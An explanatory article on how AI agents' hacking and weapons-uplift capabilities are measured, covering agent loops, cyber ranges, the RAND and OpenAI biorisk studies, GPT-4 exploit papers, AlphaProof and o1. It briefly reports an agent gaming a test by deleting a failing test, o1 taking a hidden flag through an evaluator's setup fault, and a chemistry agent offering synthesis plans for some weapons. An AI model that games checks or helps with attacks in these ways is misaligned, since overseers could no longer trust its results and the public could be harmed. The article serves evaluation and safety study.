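# Hacking and mass-casualty capabilities of AI agents, from the first proofs of concept to their successors

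## Agents, intrusions, weapons and how danger is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. Since late 2024 the most capable agents have run on reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Companies use agents for ordinary work such as programming and customer support. Governments and AI developers also watch for agents' ability to break into computer systems and to help people make mass-casualty weapons. These are biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons able to kill or gravely injure thousands.

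Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, that September. Neither was a weapon, but some observers saw them as first versions of something more dangerous. Whether those observers were right depends a good deal on how well skill at short, checkable problems carries over to long projects that can fail at many points, such as intrusions and weapons development.

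### The agent loop

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) gives a working definition of an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents, in which the model decides the order of the steps as it goes, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the order beforehand.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a harmless example to explain how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. A user asks Codex to add a diagram to the README, the text file that explains a software project. The Codex program assembles a prompt containing the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of which folder it is working in, then sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to run a command that displays the README. The program runs the command, appends the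 file's text to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then output another command request. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user without a tool request, such as a report that the diagram has been added.

The model itself only produces text. Tools turn that text into action and return information about what happened. If a command is slightly wrong, the model receives an error message and can change its next attempt, whereas a model working from memory alone has no way to discover the mistake. Willison observes that agents usually recover from their first mistakes this way.

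Scaffolding, which Bolin calls the harness, is the software around the model. It carries out the tool calls, enforces permissions and keeps the history. Keeping the history is hard because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request. Codex handles this through compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version when it grows too long.

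An agent's success also depends on its token budget, the cap on how much text, counted in pieces called tokens, the model may read and write during an attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of higher caps conducted with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The average run at the 50 million limit cost around $10, a modest expense for an attacker. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The finding covers hacking tasks, and AISI notes that it may not hold for all software engineering, as suggested by results from METR, a research non-profit that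 measures how long a task agents can complete.

A success rate therefore describes a model, a scaffold and a budget together. Evaluators sometimes choose a low budget on purpose. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it could compare them across years, and accepted that the results would understate what the models can do.

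### Stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages: survey (learning about the target and looking for weaknesses), delivery (getting into a position to exploit a weakness), breach (exploiting it to gain unauthorised access) and affect (carrying out the attacker's goal, which often includes spreading further). A persistent attacker repeats these stages. The ATT&CK catalogue, from the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed, and in August 2026 it listed fifteen attacker aims, from reconnaissance to impact. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October edition added techniques that use AI.

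One of the two main ways evaluators test an agent's hacking ability is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle in which the agent must find and return a string hidden on a vulnerable machine. The format spread because grading only requires comparing two pieces of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) notes that these puzzles mostly run on one operating system and a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and hardly ever a monitoring system to avoid. They also leave out the tedious exploration that makes up much of a real intrusion, because hobbyists wouldn't enjoy it. Ghanem suspects that the informative bottlenecks are in this exploration.

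A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ranges are more realistic than puzzles, but AISI's ranges in spring 2026 still favored the attacker because the agent started with a foothold inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

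### Stages of a weapons project

A weapons project also has four broad stages: planning, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, and delivery. An agent can act at every stage of an intrusion because all of it happens on computers, whereas a weapons project requires physical work early on. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera grants that language models help with research and planning but argues that most of what follows is physical work they do not do.

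Her argument relies on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. A laboratory manual can describe how to use a pipette, but it cannot give the reader an experienced scientist's feel for speed and angle, or the awareness that a particular incubator runs half a degree warm. Language models plainly have a great deal of written knowledge, and the line between written and tacit knowledge is not fixed. A manual technique is no longer wholly tacit once somebody films it or writes it up, and a model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a description provides help that used to require a colleague. Only people working in laboratories can find out how much of the gap this closes.

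Most evaluations concentrate on the design and production of weapons. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio describes the operational side, which includes delivery, as less well understood. The article's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made its own chemical weapon and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It could have killed far more, but its members never worked out where and how to release what they had made. Such planning is closer than bench work to what language models do well, so a test that covers only laboratory work could miss some of the danger.

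### Uplift

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with the AI than with the best other resources, usually the internet. If *p*₀ is the chance of success without the AI and *p*₁ is the chance with it, uplift is either the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀.

Absolute and relative uplift can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose an AI raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory exercise from 5% to 10%, and a trained student's from 60% to 80%. The student gains 20 percentage points and the novice only 5, but the novice's chance has doubled while the student's has grown by a third. Ratios look most alarming when the starting chance is tiny. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is a tenfold uplift, but success is still very unlikely. The expected number of extra successes is the difference in probability multiplied by the number of people who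 try. Both measures also depend on what the AI is compared with. If last year's AI models are already free to download, a new model's uplift over them may be small even when its uplift over a search engine is large.

### Capability, propensity and harm

A system's capability is what it can do when someone directs it to, and its propensity is what it does undirected. For example, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might repair the program or delete the test. Being able to delete the test is part of its capability, while how often it does so when nobody suggested it reflects its propensity. AISI's range results measure capability, since the evaluators explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access to do so. They are not evidence that the model would attack anything of its own accord.

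Real-world harm from misuse also requires a person with a motive, access to the system, a poorly defended target, and success at every stage the AI did not help with. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences and that biological attacks remain extremely rare, so few people have both the skill and the wish to kill. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to people who already have the wish. If lack of skill is what has held them back, the rarity of past attacks is little reassurance. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report, a review by a large panel of experts, found that AI systems can lower barriers to harmful biological and chemical work, but that the practical obstacles to making weapons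 leave substantial uncertainty about how much the real risk has risen.

Evaluators often measure a model's capability with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can obtain. With them on, a model that refuses a hacking task scores zero, as does a model too weak to do it, though a developer should respond to the two cases very differently. Safeguards also fail. Users can bypass some of them through prompting, a thief might copy the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model, one with public parameters, and retrain it to stop refusing. A developer therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide how strong they must be. AISI similarly argues that policymakers need an estimate of the ceiling on capability rather than a score at one fixed token budget. However, a test without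 safeguards measures a system most users will never use, and measuring how much the safeguards help requires another test with them on.

### The arithmetic of chains

If a project needs all of its *n* steps to succeed, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of how the others went, the project succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Olvera uses this calculation to argue that an unskilled weapon-maker's chances remain very low even with AI help. With seven steps at 50% each, for example, the chance of success is less than 1%.

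| Reliability of each step | All 7 steps succeed | All 32 steps succeed | Longest chain with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | practically never | 1 step |
| 90% | 48% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 97% | 81% | 38% | 22 steps |
| 99% | 93% | 72% | 68 steps |

When an agent is already reliable, small gains in accuracy at each step let it complete much longer chains of steps. Going from 97% to 99% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it cuts the failure rate to a third and so roughly triples the length of chain an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the general relation, in which the achievable length grows hyperbolically as step accuracy approaches 100%. If an agent's accuracy at each step rose from 90% to 97%, its success rate on 32-step attacks would rise from 3 in 100 to 38 in 100, and an observer who counted only completed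 attacks might well report a sudden jump.

Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report held that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of AISI's range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished them in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard, those results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. Ten attempts are too few for the decimals to mean much, but a gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the number of completed attacks.

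Uplift also compounds along a chain. If an AI raises the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 60%, the whole chain becomes 3.6 times as likely to succeed, but it still succeeds less than 3% of the time. Olvera is right that the odds stay low, and people who worry about the more than threefold increase are also right about its size.

The calculation is misleading where its assumptions fail, which happens in several places. For example, steps differ in difficulty. If one step succeeds 30% of the time and the other thirty-one always succeed, the overall chance of success is 3 in 10, the same as for thirty-two steps that each succeed 96.3% of the time. In the first case, an agent can raise its overall chance only by getting better at the one hard step.

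Failures are also not independent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a version of the chain that counts minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts that the task length an agent handles 80% of the time is about a third of the length it handles half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper whose data Ord used, found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. In a later essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant rate and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

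The curves may not support even that conclusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a single-author preprint from November, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same apparent decline. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The difference affects how much an agent gains from retrying. If an agent with a 50% success rate has an even chance on every task, it has a 97% chance of solving any given task within five tries. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, extra tries don't help. Real agents fall somewhere between, and Zhao thinks experiments that run the same task at several lengths are needed to settle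 how risk changes within a task.

Agents can also retry failed steps, which the simple calculation doesn't account for. If an agent can tell when a step has failed and has three independent tries at each, a 50% chance of completing a step becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing seven such steps rises from 0.8% to 39%. METR's researchers read through failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to a mistake, while an older one repeated the action that had failed. On an undefended range, a retry uses a few more tokens, but on a network with alert defenders it may end the attack. Olvera notes that in a laboratory, an unchecked fault may surface only three steps later, and that checking takes time and risks contamination or exposure.

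## The first demonstrations, 2016 to mid-2024

Programs could find and exploit software flaws on their own years before language models could. These early programs were narrow, and their builders drew modest conclusions. Between 2022 and mid-2024, demonstrations of generative models and GPT-4 agents in hacking, chemistry and biology prompted much larger claims. Some of those claims rested on small tests, such as one on fifteen software flaws and a one-hour classroom exercise.

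### Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge

On August 4, 2016, the American military research agency DARPA held what it called the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, each finalist's machine had to find flaws in previously unanalysed custom software, patch its own copies, and find its opponents' weaknesses before they did. The builders could not intervene. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that the game ran for 96 rounds and scored each machine on defence, attack and availability, meaning whether its software kept working. Availability multiplied the other scores, so a machine gained little by protecting a program in a way that broke it.

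Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize by a margin of 3%. It used older methods of program analysis, including fuzzing and symbolic execution, and had no language model. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in an equation, and works out which values would send the program down each of its branches. Fuzzing is fast but rarely reaches a branch that needs one exact value. Symbolic execution can solve for that value but slows down as the branches multiply, so the two work well together. Neither method lets a machine read a security bulletin or navigate a website.

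One finalist found a recreated version of a flaw so hard to detect that researchers had published papers on why automatic tools kept missing it. The organisers of DEF CON, the hacker conference that opened the same day, then invited Mayhem to play against people. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that any finish except last would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15. Walker compared the event to the first all-machine chess tournament, held in 1970, whose entrants were much weaker than the chess programs that followed.

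DARPA's stated purpose was defence. It wanted flaws patched in seconds, at a time when analysts estimated that the average flaw took ten months to be found and fixed. But the ability to find flaws is also useful for attack, and the scoring rewarded both attacking and patching.

### GPT-4 agents against websites and published flaws

Language models had the breadth that Mayhem lacked. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a browser, a command line, a code interpreter and six public documents on web security. They tested it on sandboxed websites containing 15 flaws, without telling it which flaw to look for. GPT-4 had five tries at each flaw, with ten minutes per try, and succeeded if any try reached a set goal, such as stealing private user data. It exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73%). GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open-weight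 models exploited none, many of them because they could not operate the tools.

Counting the best of five attempts is reasonable if the attacker loses nothing by failing, and Fang and colleagues defended it by arguing that an attack only has to work once. GPT-4 succeeded on 43% of single attempts. If every flaw had been equally hard, five independent attempts at that rate would have exploited about 14 of the 15. GPT-4 exploited 11 and failed every attempt on the other four, three of which the researchers had rated hard.

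The result also depended heavily on the background documents and detailed instructions given to GPT-4. Without them, its success rate fell from 73% to 13%. The researchers then ran the full agent on about 50 real websites, which they had picked because the sites looked old and poorly maintained. It found a flaw in one of them, a much less alarming rate than 73%, and that site held no personal information.

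Two months later the same group moved to flaws in real software. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that are already public but not yet patched by the target system's owner. They collected 15 from open-source software, including 14 listed in the CVE database, a public register of known flaws. Their agent took 91 lines of code. Given the register's description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries, and 40% of its tries succeeded. Nine other language models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. The scanners' result means little because, by the researchers' own account, scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously, and several of the 15 were of a kind they could not examine.

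Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one (7%), so the descriptions probably helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. The agent could also search the web, where it could have found any published walkthroughs. Within days, the security researcher Chris Rohlf rejected the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), noting that most of the 15 were familiar kinds of flaw in web frameworks.

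How much the objection matters depends on the attacker. Someone looking for zero-days, flaws nobody has reported yet, has no description to work from, so the 7% is the relevant number. Someone trying to exploit a published flaw before vulnerable systems are patched already has the description. The 87% is then a fair measure of one part of the job, but the attacker must still choose targets, get in unnoticed and do something useful afterwards. The paper's title refers only to exploiting published flaws, but many readers took it as a claim about hacking in general.

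Fifteen flaws is also a small sample. Thirteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 98%. That range assumes the flaws were drawn at random, but the researchers used ones they had managed to reproduce. They withheld the agent's instructions from the public at OpenAI's request, so outsiders could not simply rerun the test. Their cost comparison is even rougher. They estimated $8.80 per successful exploit for the agent and $25 for a human expert, but the human figure assumes half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

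The group acknowledged the main limitation in the abstract of its next paper, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, which says that agents "still perform poorly" on real flaws they did not know about beforehand. To address this, the group built a team in which a planning agent hands work to specialists in particular kinds of attack. A later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) reviews this work and reports that removing either the specialists or their undisclosed background documents cut the team's success rate to about a quarter.

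The 87% figure has been repeated more widely than the 7% figure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites only the higher one and calls the change "qualitative". That was a generous description of GPT-4 in 2024, but it fits later models better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself, starting from 18 recent Firefox security patches.

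### Early demonstrations in chemistry and biology

The best-known early warning about weapons came from drug-discovery software, not an agent or a chatbot. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) described an experiment at a small American company whose software proposed new molecules and scored them, normally penalising predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that passed their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons absent from its training data, and many were new structures predicted to be more toxic.

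Nobody made any of the proposed compounds. The program predicted their toxicity but did not establish whether anyone could synthesise, store or release them. States and terrorists also already know of compounds that are lethal enough, and Aum Shinrikyo's difficulty in Tokyo was releasing its weapon effectively, which a longer list of candidates would not have solved. The experiment did show how easily a medical tool could be turned to the opposite purpose. The researchers did it in an afternoon with ordinary commercial software and public data, and they wrote that the possibility had not previously occurred to them.

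*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a system closer to what is now called an agent. The system connected GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. When asked in plain English to carry out two well-known chemical reactions, it looked up the conditions, wrote the robot's instructions, corrected them after an error and obtained the intended products. People still moved the sample plates by hand but did not make the chemical decisions.

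In the same paper, the researchers tested the agent for misuse by asking it to synthesize 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons. It offered a plan for four and declined the other seven, five of them only after searching for information on the substance. Boiko and colleagues did not carry out the plans, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. The reactions that did succeed were textbook ones, run on equipment already set up for them. An agent could therefore act in a laboratory as well as on a computer network, if someone had already built, stocked and connected the laboratory.

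*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens, outlined how people produce them, and suggested where someone without the skills might get help. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

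That conclusion went well beyond what an hour of conversation could show. The students made nothing, and no comparison group used a search engine instead, so the exercise could not measure uplift. It did show that the chatbots of the day would discuss the subject and could quickly give a novice an organised overview. It did not show whether such an overview brings a novice appreciably closer to a weapon.

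In the biosecurity paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink distinguished language models, which could give more people access to existing knowledge and capabilities, from specialised biological design tools, which carry different risks. Of the earlier demonstrations, the toxic-molecule experiment concerned the discovery of new weapons, and the MIT exercise concerned access to known ones. The controlled studies that followed in early 2024 tested only access.

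### RAND's teams and OpenAI's participants

In January 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, 12 teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. They used four scenarios, one of them involving a doomsday cult bent on global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan.

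Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Because an attack needs both, Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets 2.2.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
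|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Scores among the four teams with LLM A ranged from 2.37 to 5.11, and the results of three extra teams fit this pattern. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they placed last and third from last even with a model's help. The third, a team of experts in language models, wrote the best plan of all 15, though fewer judges scored it and it skipped the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. That team succeeded mainly because its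 members read scientific papers diligently, and the model hardly helped.

Refusals partly explain the result. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of its users turned to search engines instead. LLM B answered more freely, but some teams lost time checking its answers. RAND therefore tested two models from summer 2023 with their safeguards on.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts were given a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. Participants had up to five hours in a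 supervised session to answer five written questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had been written with AI help.

Accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not save time. The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret because they differed from the students in both training and the model they used. Some of the gain in completeness may also come from wordiness, since a model writes down details that a person using a search engine may find but leave out.

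None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level can expect about one false positive even if there are no real effects, so the correction makes each test stricter. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested, because no correction would have been needed. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive.

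### What the null results could exclude

A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's 64% of the time. It is not the probability that the models made no difference. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which true effects would fit the data. The scores in the table give a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

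RAND's result rules out a large average effect for teams like these. Adding 0.8 points to the internet-only average gives 4.3, which on RAND's scale is still a plan with multiple flaws, far below the 7 needed for a satisfactory one. If the models of 2023 had routinely turned poor plans into workable ones, 12 teams would probably have been enough to detect it.

These studies could easily have missed a modest improvement. Mouton and colleagues say they could detect only differences of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger. The required increase is closer to twenty times, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size. OpenAI had more participants, but each comparison was between two groups of 25. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it reaches about 0.7 standard deviations,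 and the correction for multiple tests raised that threshold further.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare successes, which matter most when a single success could kill thousands. None of RAND's eight main teams with a model wrote a satisfactory plan, but zero successes in eight attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. Or suppose that AI raised a person's chance of a dangerously good answer from 2% to 8%, a fourfold increase. A group of 25 people without AI would average half a success and a group of 25 with it would average two, and no standard test could detect that difference. OpenAI pointed out that statistical convention guards mainly against false alarms, whereas in a study meant to give early warning, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. But a looser standard would have set off alarms about models that had no effect, and OpenAI admitted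 that nobody yet knew how large an effect should cause concern.

Both studies had limits that more participants would not have fixed. They assessed only written plans and answers, so they provided no evidence about tacit knowledge. No controlled trial tested AI help with laboratory work until 2025. Both studies also tested models that developers soon replaced, and Mouton and colleagues stressed that they had not measured how far those models fell short.

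Accounts of the two studies tended to omit these limits. RAND announced that language models do not raise the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this overstated the result because RAND had studied only planning. A forum post about OpenAI's study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI had reported a mild gain that it could not distinguish from chance. By 2025 RAND was publishing the opposite warning about newer systems. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

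## AlphaProof and o1, and the argument from first versions

The language models in the experiments of 2023 and early 2024 had learned mostly by imitating human text. Later in 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had also learned by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer could check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could only prove theorems, but OpenAI's o1 was a general language model, and it soon prompted warnings about where this kind of training might lead.

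### How AlphaProof proves a theorem

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and check one another's work by reading it. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a program to check every step. This check catches arguments that sound right but contain a false step, the usual failing of language models in mathematics. But people have written very little mathematics in Lean, so a model has few examples to learn from.

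Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how the company worked around the shortage. It trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and built a library of formal problems from about a million informal ones. AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. Translation errors did limited harm because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can still practice on a problem that a mistranslation has made false.

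The search for a proof works like a board game, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), which summarises an account by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system. A position is an unfinished proof, and a move is a tactic, meaning a standard proof step such as induction. Suppose the goal is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The induction tactic replaces that goal with two smaller ones, which are to show that the claim holds for *n* = 1 and that if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Lean confirms that the move is legal and returns the two new goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

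Each position allows far too many moves for a computer to try them all. A neural network therefore suggests likely tactics and estimates how promising each resulting position is. A tree search explores the promising branches further and returns to the others when those fail. DeepMind had used the same approach in AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, but had to adapt it for proofs that split into several goals. Every goal must be proved, whereas a chess player needs only one winning move, so AlphaProof values a split by its hardest goal.

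Whenever the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the system trains the network on it, which makes the network more likely to suggest useful steps. The improved network solves harder problems, and the system trains it on those proofs too. DeepMind ran this cycle on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations on the contest problems and trained on those until it found a full solution to the original.

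People translated the six contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. This comparison doesn't account for time. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others.

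AlphaProof can act only inside the proof checker. It has no browser or command line, and its outputs can only advance a proof or fail to advance it. Its range is limited even within mathematics. Nature Asia (2025), announcing the method's publication in Nature, mentioned the developers' caveat that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an independent assessment, judged that it could not do anything people would consider creative, but suggested that the formal checker might make the system easier to scale up. The checker allows practically unlimited practice without human graders. Any worry about AlphaProof is therefore about its training method, which other systems can use.

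### How o1 learned to reason

o1 also learned by trial and error, but it works in ordinary text and on any subject. Before answering, it writes out a chain of thought, a long stretch of working that OpenAI keeps hidden from users. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails.

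OpenAI did not disclose there which problems it used or exactly how it rewarded the answers. In the usual form of such training, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, if the answer is code, runs it against tests. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate good reasoning. For example, if attempts that include double-checking succeed more often, the model comes to double-check more often.

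o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more inference compute. OpenAI plotted both on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computation, so steady gains require rapidly growing amounts of it. On AIME, an American school contest with short numerical answers, GPT-4o averaged 12%. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, so 64 times the computation removed about a third of the errors. It averaged 93% when a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts.

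Programming problems showed more clearly how much depends on telling good answers from bad. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. It would have averaged 156 had it picked its submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no method of selection, it scored 362, above the gold threshold. The model could write gold-medal programs but could not reliably tell which ones they were, so it did much better when the contest's judging software identified them.

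OpenAI did not regard o1 as very dangerous. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, the company based the medium rating on internal and external assessments. In the system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI rated o1 low for cybersecurity. It gave the weapons rating because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it did not think the model could make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill. In one hacking test, the target failed to start, and the model obtained the hidden string through a fault in the test system that the evaluators had left open by mistake.

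### The argument from first versions

Within ten days of o1's release, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned in Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024) that a deceptive AI could be dangerous, and called for "much stronger safety tests". Deception relates only indirectly to weapons and hacking. Since o1 could do little harm by OpenAI's ratings, his warning applies most to the models that would follow it.

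Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, made a much stronger claim in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky calling this result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is well short of weapons grade, but most of the enrichment work is done and the same equipment can finish it. The comparison holds only if most of the work toward dangerously advanced AI is also done and can be finished with existing tools.

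Neither man set the argument out in steps, but it needs roughly these:

1. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems produces real skill, and does not merely help a model repeat answers it has seen.
2. The skill grows as developers spend more on training and inference.
3. No ceiling is near.
4. What works in mathematics also works for harmful tasks, such as breaking into computers or making weapons.

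If all four hold, the successors of o1 will be able to do serious harm even though o1 could not.

Chess is the obvious counterexample. Chess programs worked, improved with computing power and far surpassed human players, but they never became able to do anything else. AlphaZero, the source of AlphaProof's search method, is one of them. The comparison fits o1 less well, because OpenAI applied the training to a general model that already knew a good deal about software and biology and could operate tools. Transfer from mathematics is still the weakest part of the argument, because progress on theorems alone could never establish it.

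Another difficulty is that a first version is easy to recognise once people have seen the later ones. Mayhem looked like a first version in 2016, when Mike Walker compared its tournament with the chess programs of 1970. Machines did become much better at hacking, but through language-model agents, which came from a different line of research. A fair test of the argument therefore has to follow the particular method that worried observers in 2024, and the longest record of that method is in mathematics.

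### The record in mathematics

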